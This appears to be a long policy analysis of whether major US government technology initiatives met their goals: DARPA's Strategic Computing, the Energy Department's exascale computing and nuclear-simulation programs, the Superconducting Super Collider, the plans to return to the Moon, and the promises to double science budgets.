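In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military, began a ten-year program to develop machine intelligence by advancing chips, computer designs and AI software together. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research over the decade, according to a library summary of *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding.

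Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a disagreement among the program's leaders about whether to promise specific results. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought research was too uncertain for such promises. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would not pay for a "technology base" unless it knew what the military would get. Cooper prevailed, and DARPA promised a computerized assistant for fighter pilots, battle management software for naval commanders and a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield. It also set numerical targets, including software that could understand 10,000 spoken words in an office or 500 in a noisy place.

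Some of the parts progressed well. By 1987 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a system that recognized 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy. The pilot's assistant passed its first major test in March 1988. In a cockpit simulation it found a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to do 30 minutes of work, but its designers had expected this and were counting on faster computers. The Air Force was enthusiastic, and after another demonstration in 1989 it moved the project toward use in combat. By about 1991, however, it was clear that the assistant would never enter service.

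DARPA also ended the vehicle project before the Army had anything it could use, but the Navy used some of the battle management software at its Pacific Fleet headquarters. The initiative scores "not met" because the program ended without the machine intelligence it had promised, and at most one of its three military systems reached its intended users. Its defenders can reasonably say that the research was valuable. Roland and Shiman found that even veterans of the program disagreed about its goals and achievements, which suggests that the billion-dollar program never had one clear endpoint.

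The Strategic Computing Initiative is a difficult case for the argument that having a customer helps a program deliver, because the armed services were going to use all three systems. But DARPA was developing the technology for other organizations, each of which could decide not to adopt it. NASA did not face this risk because it would use its own technology. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask whether the agency responsible for the goal will itself use the result than whether the technology has an intended customer.

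### The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative

The Department of Energy began a program with a very similar name in the mid-1990s, for a different purpose. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and the department needed another way to check that its aging warheads would work. It planned to simulate nuclear explosions in three dimensions. It calculated that this would require a computer capable of 100 trillion operations per second, about 10,000 times the power of the machines that weapons designers had originally used.

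The department wanted the computers and the simulations by fiscal 2004, while experienced designers were still there to compare the results with real tests. In 1995 the fastest computer in the world managed about 0.17 trillion operations per second on the standard test, so speeds would have to double roughly every year for nine years. The department planned to build on products that computer companies were already developing and link thousands of processors together.

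GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1999) severely criticized the program's management. The strategic plan was out of date, the laboratories had prepared annual plans only sporadically, and milestones were poorly defined. One milestone, called "micro-aging," had been due in 1997. Los Alamos officials had not heard of it and thought it belonged to Sandia, another weapons laboratory. Sandia officials believed they had met it but could not say exactly what it had required. The laboratories had met most of their deadlines for delivering computers, although not every machine had passed its acceptance tests. Half of Sandia's software projects were behind schedule.

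The auditors also found that cost estimates for fiscal 1996 through 2001 had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, with a projected total of $5.2 billion through 2004. The department had announced a world speed record for a machine at Los Alamos without mentioning that the test was much easier than the one in the contract, on which the machine would have run half as fast. A year earlier, according to Nextgov's *GAO: DOE supercomputers underused, underscrutinized* (1998), GAO had found that the department was using only 59 percent of its existing supercomputers' capacity. The department agreed to improve its planning but refused to put the initiative under its strictest form of oversight.

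The initiative still came close to its schedule. Scientists announced the first full three-dimensional simulations of a weapon in 2002, and a computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory passed 100 trillion operations per second in 2005. That was a few months after fiscal 2004 ended, so the initiative scores "met late". Computers were getting faster anyway, so forecasters had good reason to expect success.

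The two computing programs differed in all three conditions. The weapons laboratories had a numerical target, a technology that was already improving quickly, and machines they would run themselves. Strategic Computing had a broad ambition, some technology that was not ready, and users in other organizations. Two programs are too few to show which difference mattered most. The comparison does show that a clear technical target can be met despite poor planning, as long as funding continues. But nobody could tell whether the laboratories had met many of their undefined software milestones.

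### Judging "within reach" before launch

Whether a goal was "within reach" is easier to judge afterward, which weakens this explanation. Mohsin argues that people could tell the Moon was attainable because a man had already orbited the Earth, but that man was a Soviet cosmonaut. When Kennedy spoke to Congress, the United States had about 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, NASA had not chosen a route to the Moon, and nobody had ever docked two spacecraft. If Apollo had failed, historians could have used the same facts to explain why it was hopeless. Similarly, *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that it was too early for many of Strategic Computing's goals. That may be true, but it would have been more useful to know in 1983, when the program began.

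One reply is that experts often wrote down their views at the time, so anyone can check them. On April 29, 1961, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Vice President Lyndon Johnson that an all-out effort could land a crew on the Moon in 1967 or 1968. The landing came in 1969. Before Strategic Computing began, Kahn had doubts about promising specific systems. In 1984 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists, argued that the software for such systems would be unreliable in battle because its designers could not foresee every situation.

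These examples help, but they were chosen after the programs' outcomes were known. In January 1961 a committee advising Kennedy urged him to play down Project Mercury, which was preparing to put the first American in orbit. A forecaster who relied on that committee might have bet against Apollo. Expert criticism can also mislead. Scientists attacked the Human Brain Project from the start because the necessary technology did not exist, but critics of the Human Genome Project had made much the same complaint. The genome project's planners dealt with the problem by planning to wait for cheaper sequencing. Such a plan is a better sign that a program will deliver than the absence of critics.

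The RAND study partly supports the idea that people can judge readiness in advance. Merrow and colleagues emphasize that managers can measure the causes of cost growth early in a project, but the companies' engineers scored the impurity problems after the plants were built. The share of cost in unproven technology is a fairer test because it came from estimates made at the time. On its own, it explains about 28 percent of the variation in estimating error, much less than the full equation. It is useful, but far from enough to reliably identify which projects will succeed.

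A forecaster can reduce the hindsight problem by choosing the rule before looking at outcomes. One sensible rule is to take the latest assessment written before the initiative began, by people who would not receive its money, and count the steps in the plan that nobody had yet demonstrated. This rule would exclude von Braun's assessment, because he was going to build the rocket, and it would leave some initiatives with no usable assessment. An initiative with many goals, such as the Genesis Mission with its 20 or more challenges, needs a separate assessment for each goal.

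## The National Strategic Computing Initiative: one order, five objectives

The National Strategic Computing Initiative had five very different objectives, so a forecaster would have done better to predict each one separately. President Obama created it in July 2015 with a single executive order that gave ten agencies the five objectives and put one council in charge of them all. Only one objective, building an exascale computer, then received large dedicated funding and its own project office. The five objectives shared the same presidents, decade and Congresses, whereas separate initiatives usually differ in all three.

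The order was about high-performance computing, which means using very powerful machines to run simulations and analyze data. The White House's *Creating a National Strategic Computing Initiative* (2015) lists these objectives:

1. Exascale: speed up delivery of a "capable exascale computing system" that would perform about 100 times better than the 10-petaflop machines of the time, across a range of programs the government needs. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and an exascale machine can do a thousand times as many.
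2. Simulation and data analysis: bring together the technologies for these two kinds of computing, which had developed separately.
3. Future chips: establish, within 15 years, "a viable path forward" for when ordinary semiconductors stop improving.
4. The national ecosystem: increase the capacity of the country's networks, software and trained workforce, and make powerful computers easier to use.
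5. Public-private collaboration: develop lasting partnerships so that government, industry and universities share the benefits.

Only the exascale objective had a number for performance, and only the one on future chips had a date.

Obama sorted the agencies into three groups. The Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the NSF were the lead agencies. The Energy Department would build the exascale system through its Office of Science and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons. Defense would concentrate on data analysis, and the NSF on scientific discovery, the wider ecosystem and the workforce. Two agencies would do basic research. NIST would work on measurement, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, would work on alternatives to semiconductor computing. The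 remaining five were NASA, NIH, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service. They would explain what they needed from new machines and could help test them.

The directors of OSTP and OMB chaired the council, which had 90 days to write a plan and had to document progress annually for the next five years. The chairs also had to give the president a yearly status report. In July 2016 the council published a strategic plan with 71 efforts, of which 40 belonged to the lead agencies, 19 to the two research agencies and 12 to the other five.

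### The exascale objective

The order gave no deadline for an exascale machine. Physics Today's *Obama establishes supercomputing initiative* (2015) reported a 2025 goal, and the council's 2016 plan gave the mid-2020s, so the end of 2025 is a reasonable deadline. The Energy Department's Frontier computer reached exascale in May 2022, so the objective scores "met on time".

GAO found that the department had obligated, or legally committed, about $2.2 billion for exascale computing from fiscal 2016 through 2020. Congress provided about $897 million for the three machines and their facilities in fiscal 2017 through 2020: $480 million for Aurora, $338 million for Frontier and $79 million for El Capitan, which was at an earlier stage.

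A fast machine is of little use without programs that can run on it, so the department also set up the Exascale Computing Project, which cost $1.8 billion over about seven years. *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* (Heroux, 2023) reports that the project supported about 1,000 people at national laboratories, universities and companies. The department funded it like a construction project and tracked it with earned-value accounting, in which each task has a planned cost that the project "earns" when the task is done. Managers divide the total earned by actual spending to get a cost index, and by the planned cost of the work due by that date to get a schedule index. A cost index above 1 means the project is under budget, and a schedule index above 1 means it is ahead of schedule.

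The project's last director reported a cost index of 1.02 and a schedule index of 1.00 in *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024). The cost index means that the project completed $1.02 of planned work for every dollar it spent, and it stayed within its approved total of $1.81 billion. Managers set the schedule baseline in June 2019, about three years after the project began, and changed the baseline through 366 formal requests. Two of the changes were three-month extensions, together worth $58 million, because the computers were late. The schedule index of 1.00 therefore means only that the project kept to its amended schedule.

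The department also agreed in advance on four measures of success. The final scores come from Kothe (2025), in *Exascale Computing Project*, a retrospective by a former director:

| What the project promised | Minimum to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 scientific programs perform at least 50 times better | Half of them | 10 of 11 |
| 14 other programs can run a demanding test problem | Half of them | 12 of 14 |
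| Software products work together on the new machines | 34 of 68 points | 63.5 points |
| Six companies deliver 267 research milestones | 80 percent | 267 |

A passing mark of one half is low for three of the four measures, but the results far exceeded it, and outside specialists reviewed the evidence. The 50-fold target was also lower than the 100-fold gain in Obama's order, but by May 2024 nine of the 11 programs had beaten it, with gains of 70 to 3,467 times, and seven of those nine had passed 100. That is close enough to the order, which asked for "approximately" 100 times across a range of uses.

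The 267 milestones came from the PathForward contracts, under which the department paid Intel, AMD, Nvidia, IBM, HPE and Cray more than $280 million for risky hardware research. The companies covered 40 to 50 percent of the cost. Some of the results, including an AMD processor design and a high-speed network, went into the exascale machines. Because the department was paying for the research and would also buy the computers, it could steer the companies toward what it needed.

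### Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

The department planned three exascale computers at three laboratories, and all of them were late.

| Machine | Laboratory | Planned | Passed one exaflop | In regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 2021 | May 2022 | April 2023 |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | 2021 | May 2024 | January 2025 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California | 2023 | November 2024 | 2025 |

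These dates followed earlier ones that the field had missed. Around 2010, many American researchers hoped for an exascale machine by about 2018. Aurora began as a smaller machine of 180 petaflops, due in 2018, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer*. Intel then cancelled the chip planned for Aurora. In October 2017, *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System* (Feldman, 2017) reported that the department was rewriting the contract for a machine of more than one exaflop in 2021.

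Intel then had trouble manufacturing the new chips too, and the department moved Aurora to 2022. Workers finished installing it in June 2023. It reached 1.01 exaflops on the May 2024 ranking of the world's fastest computers, using 87 percent of the machine. Researchers got regular access in January 2025, according to *Aurora's First Year*, from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. That was about four years after the 2021 target and seven after the original one.

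Frontier's problems were smaller but more varied. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* describes a plan to install the machine by July 2021. That May, the manufacturer showed the laboratory a list of 150 essential parts, mostly ordinary components such as voltage regulators, that nobody could find because the pandemic had disrupted supply chains. The last cabinet arrived in October. By the May 2022 deadline for the world ranking, Frontier had reached 614 petaflops, barely half the speed its designers had promised. Engineers traced the slowdown to a debugging option that was on by default in a software library. They turned it off, and on May 27 the machine ran at 1.1 exaflops. The ranking's organizers accepted the late result.

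Shilov reports in *US Government's Aurora Supercomputer Delayed Due to Intel's 7nm Setback* that in March 2020 the department said El Capitan would use AMD chips and reach 2 exaflops in 2023. In May 2024 Diachin still expected it in the middle or second half of that year. El Capitan took first place in the November 2024 ranking at 1.74 exaflops, and the National Nuclear Security Administration now uses it for classified work on the weapons stockpile.

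The objective was met on time even though every machine was late, because the 2016 plan allowed several years of slack and the department had ordered more than one computer. Aurora was supposed to be first. If the department had relied on it alone, the United States would have reached exascale in 2024, shortly before the deadline. Frontier used another company's chips, so Intel's difficulties did not affect it.

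### How the Exascale Computing Project ended

At a review on April 17, 2024, reviewers agreed that the project had met its performance measures, would finish within its budget and was ready to close. Diachin described the project as delivered on time and under budget. Kothe, who had run it earlier, gave a more mixed account, saying it had "started rocky and finished with no formal next phase".

The rocky start was partly due to funding. In 2016 and 2017 the department moved a large sum into the project from its existing computing research division, which disrupted the work of many researchers there. Some of the money dedicated to exascale was therefore not new. Both directors said that absorbing research programs had favored short-term results over longer-term ones. Kothe also estimated that unnecessary construction-style procedures had added about 10 percent to the project's cost and time.

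In September 2020, an advisory subcommittee recommended that the department create a permanent program to maintain the software. When the project closed, the department instead spread the work among a group of smaller organizations. About half of the application teams kept at least half of their funding, and many teams broke up. Diachin reported that key people had left because there was no coordinated plan for what came next. Kothe also regretted spending less than 5 percent of the budget on AI. It had taken six months to persuade the department to start any formal AI work.

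Kothe and Diachin had good reason to present the project favorably, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise. The criticisms don't change the score, because Obama's order called for a capable system and did not cover maintaining it. But they matter for judging how much the country will get from the investment. The possible benefits Kothe lists include better catalysts, cheaper particle accelerators and small nuclear reactors, and most of these will take years to appear, if they do.

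### The other four objectives

GAO sent the ten agencies a questionnaire about their unclassified work between July 2015 and March 2021, and interviewed officials and ten outside experts from universities and industry. Nearly five years after the 2016 plan, the agencies reported that they had taken steps on all 71 of its efforts but finished none. They described 69 as "ongoing", and the Energy Department called one of its efforts mostly complete and another partially complete.

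Many of the efforts described as "ongoing", such as supporting research or training people, have no natural end, so the label doesn't necessarily mean an agency fell short. But readers can't tell from the label whether an agency is halfway there or has hardly started. Some agencies and outside experts told GAO that progress on future chips was hard to judge because the technologies were at an early stage.

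The agencies did produce results that people could use:

- For simulation and data analysis, the NSF paid for Frontera, a large university supercomputer in Texas that began operating in 2019, and NOAA moved more than 130 sets of weather and other data onto commercial cloud systems.
- For future chips, NIST set up a consortium with universities and companies to develop a quantum computing industry.
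- For the national ecosystem, the NSF started a training program that had made 75 awards by fiscal 2020.
- For public-private collaboration, more than 120 companies used Defense Department software for teaching aircraft design, and several agencies joined companies and universities in giving researchers free computing time to study COVID-19.

Some of this would probably have happened without the initiative. Officials told GAO that they had mostly pursued the objectives through existing programs that matched them. Only the Energy Department, for its exascale work, and the NSF received additional money, and the NSF's increase was not tied to the plan. The amounts agencies reported varied widely. NOAA cited nearly $3.8 million over five years, about one six-hundredth of what the Energy Department obligated for exascale.

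Six agencies (Energy, Homeland Security, IARPA, NASA, NIST and NOAA) named lack of funding as their greatest challenge. Agencies have an incentive to tell auditors they need more money, so this answer alone proves little. NIST was more specific, saying that its research on alternative chip materials slowed when expected funding did not arrive. The Energy Department said other agencies lacked the money to adapt its exascale software for their own work.

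All four objectives score "not checkable". In 2015, nobody could have specified a clear test of whether two kinds of computing had become more coherent, or whether a collaboration was "enduring". The objective on future chips has a 2030 deadline, but no one has defined the "viable path forward" it calls for, and a supporter could already cite research on quantum computers as one.

### Meetings and reports that stopped

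To carry out the plan, the council created a joint program office, where agencies presented their progress at monthly meetings. NASA told GAO that it had presented two or three times, while the Department of Homeland Security was not involved. Energy Department and NSF officials said the office stopped meeting regularly after January 2017, the month Trump succeeded Obama. According to OSTP, the office last met in June 2019 and cancelled later meetings while agencies worked on an update to the strategy.

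OSTP officials told the auditors that they did not know of any progress reports from the council, although Obama had ordered annual reports from 2016 through 2020. The closest substitute was an appendix to the president's fiscal 2018 budget documents, which summarized what agencies had done in 2016. Later budget documents had nothing similar. The Energy Department continued to report on the exascale project through its own reviews. University and industry researchers said the lack of reports made it hard to see what the agencies had achieved and what remained to be done.

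### The 2020 plan and its progress report

In November 2020 the National Science and Technology Council replaced the 2016 plan with a new one. The new plan had four objectives, and exascale was no longer one of them, since the first machine was already on order. The 2016 plan had assigned specific activities to each agency, but the new one did not. Energy Department officials who helped draft it told GAO they had kept it broad so that other agencies would agree to it.

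GAO's auditors rated the plan against their six characteristics of a national strategy. Two analysts scored it separately on a four-point scale, and a third settled any differences. They found that it:

- fully addressed roles and coordination
- substantially addressed its purpose and scope
- partially addressed goals and measures, because it had no performance measures or process for monitoring progress
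- partially addressed problems and risks
- did not address resources
- did not address integration with other strategies.

GAO rated the plan highest on coordination, although the office meant to coordinate the work had not met for more than a year when the plan came out. GAO was rating only the document, which in this case poorly reflected how the agencies were behaving.

OSTP accepted GAO's recommendations but argued that a federal strategy could not include costs, because agencies write strategies before they know their budgets. It added that agencies do not usually commit to milestones until they have the money. This is a fair description of how appropriations work, but it means that readers of a new strategy cannot tell which objectives will be funded, which mattered a great deal for the 2015 order.

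OSTP published a more detailed roadmap in May 2022, which assigned activities to agencies and explained how the plan fitted with related programs. A progress report, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2021* (2024), followed in June 2024, almost nine years after Obama's order and three and a half years after the plan. It claims significant progress, but it presents "select highlights" and says the list is not comprehensive. It also describes the country's computing resources as still only loosely connected and says that connecting them will take more work. The report shows what the agencies did but not how close they came to any target, because the plan had none.

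GAO had recommended yearly reports. OSTP said it would publish one every three years, and GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation. The recommendation to include all six characteristics is still open because neither the roadmap nor the progress report has performance measures. In June 2025, GAO removed that recommendation from its priority list but repeated that OSTP should carry it out (*Priority Open Recommendations*, 2025). A year later, GAO reported that the government's quantum computing strategy also lacked performance measures.

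### What set exascale apart

All five objectives had the same council, joint office and missing reports. Since the exascale objective succeeded anyway, the government-wide management structure was evidently not necessary for it. But the Energy Department had built its own. Its two branches signed an agreement, the six laboratories leading the project signed another, and a board of directors oversaw the work. Independent reviewers also checked the project every year, and in March 2022 Kothe and Diachin (2022) reported that the reviewers had found it on track. This supports only the narrow conclusion that a single agency can deliver without much help from the White House if it runs its own project well.

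The exascale objective was the only clear success. It had by far the most dedicated money, but it also had three other advantages, so the money may not have made the difference.

Of the five objectives, exascale computing had the clearest goal and the technology closest to ready. In 2008 experts had worried that an exascale machine would need billions of watts of electricity and crash every few minutes. By 2016 graphics chips had eased the power problem, and the council expected exascale systems to be on the market by the middle or end of the 2020s anyway, so the government was mainly trying to get one a few years sooner. The Energy Department was also an eager customer that would run the machines in its own laboratories, as it had in the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1990s.

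Congress and OMB may also have funded exascale because these advantages already made it look likely to succeed. Kothe observed that both like projects with measurable results. The department had paid companies for exascale-related hardware research even before PathForward, and it had announced the original Aurora contract in 2015. Some of the success may therefore be due to work that was under way before Obama signed the order.

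Some evidence still suggests that money mattered in its own right. NIST's slowdown on chip materials is one example, although it rests on the agency's own account. Frontier is a better example because the department could not have bought a $600 million computer with an existing research budget, however clear the goal was. Dedicated money is close to a requirement for large machines. For objectives such as better training or collaboration, more money would have paid for more activity, but nobody could have said whether that activity had achieved the goal.

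To separate the effect of money from that of a clear goal, a researcher would need a vague objective with a large budget or a precise one with no budget. Obama's order contains neither, so in practice it provides one comparison, between exascale and the other four objectives, rather than five independent cases.

How the initiative as a whole counts in a base rate depends on which goal is used to judge it. It is fair to enter it as "met on time" based on exascale, which was the order's most specific promise and the one reporters picked out at the time. Judged by the order's opening aim, to "maximize the benefits" of powerful computing, it would have to be entered as "not checkable". A forecaster reading the order in July 2015 could not have known which objectives Congress would fund, but could have seen that only the exascale objective was precise enough to bet on.

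## Funding: authorization, appropriation and changes of administration

Congress kept funding the exascale computers under Obama, Trump and Biden, but many initiatives lose their funding before they finish. Congress or the president may cancel a program openly. Congress may also starve a program more slowly, by letting it continue with much less money than its plan requires. Other programs are renamed, losing their name and perhaps their office while the staff carry on elsewhere.

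A list of closed offices may not show whether their work was cancelled or moved elsewhere. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they tried to close three science agencies in the Interior Department. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) describes the results. The Bureau of Mines closed, losing its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service also closed, but most of its people and work moved to the third target, the U.S. Geological Survey, which survived.

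### How often agencies and programs end

Lewis used the government's annual manual to list the 426 agencies that presidents and Congress created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them (59 percent) had ended by the close of 1997. Political scientists used to say that government agencies almost never end. Lewis did not count an agency as ended if it only changed its name or moved intact to another department.

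Lewis then estimated what made an existing agency more likely to end in a given year. The chance was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. If 4 in 100 agencies would otherwise close in a year, about 7 would close under an opposing president. The chance was about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress, because an agency's defenders had less power to block its closure. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action.

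A second study, Lewis (2004), *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated agency lifetimes directly. Lewis modeled the logarithm of an agency's lifetime as a sum of terms for its features plus random error. Creation by statute added 0.49 to the logarithm, which makes the typical lifetime about 1.6 times as long. An agency with none of the other features in the equation would have an even chance of lasting about 16 years if Congress created it and about 10 years if the executive branch did.

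Lewis reports that a statute raised an agency's chance of surviving 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points. The paper also reports a gain of 20 to 30 points at 50 years, but its published coefficients imply a gap of at most about 14 points at any age. The 15-year figure is therefore safer, and 15 years is closer to the length of most initiatives. Having its own line in the federal budget did not detectably lengthen an agency's life.

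Programs do not necessarily become safer from closure as they get older. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of closure does not simply fall with age, and they argue that politicians close an agency only after they have learned something about it. They also found that closures are least likely when deficits are high, which they attribute to the cost of closing an agency.

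Programs are a closer stand-in for initiatives than agencies, which are only a rough one. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed the spending of federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. They found that programs face a substantial risk of ending, which depends heavily on how far the party makeup of Congress has shifted since the program began. For *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, Kasdin and McCann (2022) surveyed budget officials and congressional staff and then analyzed OMB data. They also found that changes in party control of Congress mattered, as did the president's budget request.

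These results apply only partly to research initiatives. Lewis excluded research institutions and programs too small for the government manual, so most initiatives like those in the earlier sections would not have qualified. An initiative also usually belongs to an agency that lasts longer than it does. NASA, for example, has existed under every president since Eisenhower, during which time several of its Moon programs have ended. Lewis's data also count an agency that loses half its budget as surviving, although such a cut would probably keep an initiative from meeting a ten-year goal.

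Based on the studies, it is reasonable to expect that a change of party endangers an initiative and that a statute helps somewhat. The histories of large science initiatives support the first expectation less than one might think.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

In January 1987 President Ronald Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring 54 miles around that would smash protons together to study the basic structure of matter. The Department of Energy chose a site near Waxahachie, Texas. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016), a history of the project, describes it as an attempt to regain American leadership in a field where Europe was pulling ahead.

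The estimated cost rose at almost every stage:

| When | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 1982, first discussions | $2 billion to $3 billion |
| January 1987, Reagan's approval | $4.4 billion |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion |
| 1991 | $8.25 billion |
| June 1993, GAO | more than $11 billion |

Part of the early rise was expected inflation, because the $4.4 billion estimate was in 1988 dollars and came to $5.3 billion with inflation included. The later increases were real. In 1989 a senior department official had promised to build the machine for $5.9 billion or not at all.

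Congress's funding decisions caused some of the cost growth. GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) estimated that annual limits on funding would prolong construction and add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. The department also left $1.2 billion out of its 1991 estimate because it expected other sources to cover that amount. Adding the $1.2 billion and GAO's lower figure of $1.6 billion to the 1991 estimate gives just over $11 billion. Riordan agrees that yearly appropriations usually fell short, which delayed the work and raised its cost.

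Supporters had counted on foreign governments to pay part of the cost. GAO reported that by February 1993 the department expected only about $400 million of the $1.7 billion it wanted from abroad.

The House voted 331–92 in 1989 to go ahead with building the collider. In October 1993 it voted against the project by nearly two to one, and Congress ended it. *Looking Back* (1993), written days later for the American Institute of Physics, notes that few opponents disputed the science. Many were new members who had promised to cut spending, and 81 of the 113 freshmen who took part in the key House vote opposed the collider. President Bill Clinton sent letters supporting it but, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), did not telephone members or offer concessions.

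By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million, and workers had dug about 14.5 miles of tunnel. GAO's *Federal Research* (April 1994) reported that the department estimated the shutdown would cost $568 million, not including the $539 million refund Texas demanded. The goal is scored "not met".

The collider fits poorly with the finding that high deficits protect programs, since the deficit was one of the main reasons Congress canceled it. It also shows that a change of administration can affect a program even when the new president doesn't want to cancel it. Clinton replaced a Texan president who had championed the project, and his arrival coincided with that of a large class of new House members.

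By comparison, Europe's Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson even though its estimated cost rose more than 50 percent, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. Riordan points out that its laboratory, CERN, answers to a council of member states and did not face a yearly fight over whether to continue. The council also withheld final approval until more than 20 nations had made firm commitments. But CERN also had an existing tunnel, a smaller machine and an experienced team, so steady funding alone doesn't explain its success.

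### Three plans to return to the Moon

NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. Since the last Apollo landing in 1972, three presidents have proposed returning to the Moon.

George H. W. Bush proposed the Space Exploration Initiative on July 20, 1989, the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11. Astronauts would return to the Moon "to stay" and then go to Mars, and Bush later set a 2019 deadline for reaching Mars. A NASA study that autumn led to estimates of about $500 billion over 20 to 30 years. Congress provided almost none of the money Bush requested, and NASA closed its exploration office soon after Clinton took office. The initiative is scored "not met" and is a clear case of starvation, because Congress had already refused to fund it while Bush was president.

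George W. Bush tried a cheaper approach in January 2004. Under the program that became known as Constellation, NASA would retire the space shuttle, build new rockets and a capsule, and land on the Moon by 2020. Bush asked for only $1 billion extra over five years and expected NASA to move another $11 billion from its other work. A Republican Congress endorsed the plan in a 2005 NASA authorization law, and a Democratic Congress did so again in 2008.

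In 2009 an independent committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine concluded that Constellation's goals did not match its budget. The committee estimated that a worthwhile exploration program would need about $3 billion more a year, and that without it NASA would have no money for a lunar lander until well into the 2030s, if ever. Obama proposed canceling Constellation in February 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it. This report scores the 2020 goal as "not met".

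Congress resisted the cancellation. The appropriations law for fiscal 2010 had barred NASA from ending Constellation without later congressional approval, so NASA had to keep paying for a rocket it no longer planned to fly. In October 2010 Congress passed another authorization law, which kept the Orion capsule and ordered NASA to build a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, under existing contracts as far as practicable. Constellation's lunar lander and deadline were dropped, but its capsule and many of its contractors continued in the renamed program.

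The capsule and the rocket are now part of Artemis. Trump told NASA in December 2017 to return to the Moon, and in March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence set a deadline of 2024. Biden kept Artemis, making it the first of the three programs to continue under a president of the other party. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2021 that Artemis would cost $93 billion from fiscal 2012 through 2025, including years of work on the capsule and rocket before the program was named.

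Even so, Congress did not fund every part equally. For fiscal 2021 NASA requested about $3.3 billion for lunar landers and received $850 million, so at first it could afford only one of the two companies it had hoped to hire. The rocket and the capsule, which were backed by law and had supporters in several states, fared much better. When the administration proposed in 2025 to retire both after the third Artemis mission, Congress included $4.1 billion for more rockets in that year's reconciliation law.

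Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, but the program has not yet landed anyone there. The 2024 landing goal is therefore scored "not met" for now. Trump's latest space policy order, from December 2025, sets a target of 2028. Steady funding does not guarantee that a project finishes on time. The rocket was steadily funded, but it first flew in November 2022, almost six years after the 2010 law's deadline of the end of 2016.

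### Promises to double the science budget

An input goal such as a budget level ought to be the easiest kind for Congress to meet, since Congress controls the money. In January 2006 George W. Bush launched the American Competitiveness Initiative, a plan to double the combined budgets of the NSF, the Energy Department's Office of Science and NIST's core laboratory programs, from $9.75 billion in fiscal 2006 to $19.45 billion in fiscal 2016.

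Congress went further in the America COMPETES Act of 2007, which authorized enough funding to double the budgets in about seven years. The House passed the final version 367–57. But appropriations were below the authorized amounts from the start, and a second COMPETES Act in January 2011 slowed the authorized pace to doubling in about 11 years. In fiscal 2016 the three agencies received about $13.6 billion, 40 percent more than ten years earlier, or roughly 20 percent more after inflation. Before inflation, their budgets grew 3.4 percent a year, less than the 7.2 percent needed to double in ten years, so the goal is rated "not met".

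The agencies did get about $5 billion from the economic stimulus law of 2009, but that was a single payment. The stimulus also provided the first funding, $400 million, for one of the Act's best-known creations, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, which funds risky energy technology. Congress had authorized the agency in 2007 but left it without money for a year and a half.

In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress again authorized more money than it appropriated. The Act itself provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, but its science part mostly authorized future spending, about $170 billion over five years, including $81 billion for the NSF. It also authorized $10 billion for regional technology hubs, which received $500 million in the first year.

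The NSF's record under this Act and three earlier laws shows how much an authorization is worth:

| Law | Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Authorization Act of 2002 | 2007 | $9.8 billion | $5.9 billion | 60% |
| America COMPETES Act of 2007 | 2010 | $8.1 billion | $6.9 billion | 85% |
| COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 | 2013 | $8.3 billion | $6.9 billion | 83% |
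| CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |

In all four cases, assuming no change in the NSF's budget would have been a better forecast than using the authorized amounts. The agency had about $4.8 billion in the year of the 2002 law, $5.9 billion in 2007, $6.9 billion in 2010 and $8.8 billion in 2022. For 2026, a forecast of no change from 2022 was off by about 1 percent, while the authorized amount was twice the actual budget.

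Funding under the CHIPS and Science Act began to fall short of authorized levels while Biden was still president. The NSF received $9.9 billion of an authorized $11.9 billion in fiscal 2023, and $9.1 billion of an authorized $15.6 billion in 2024. The Office of Science came closer, with $8.1 billion of an authorized $8.9 billion in 2023. Through fiscal 2026, the NSF had received about $37 billion of the $62 billion authorized. Congress would have to provide about $44 billion in fiscal 2027 to reach the five-year total. The funding goal is formally "not yet due", but it will almost certainly be rated "not met".

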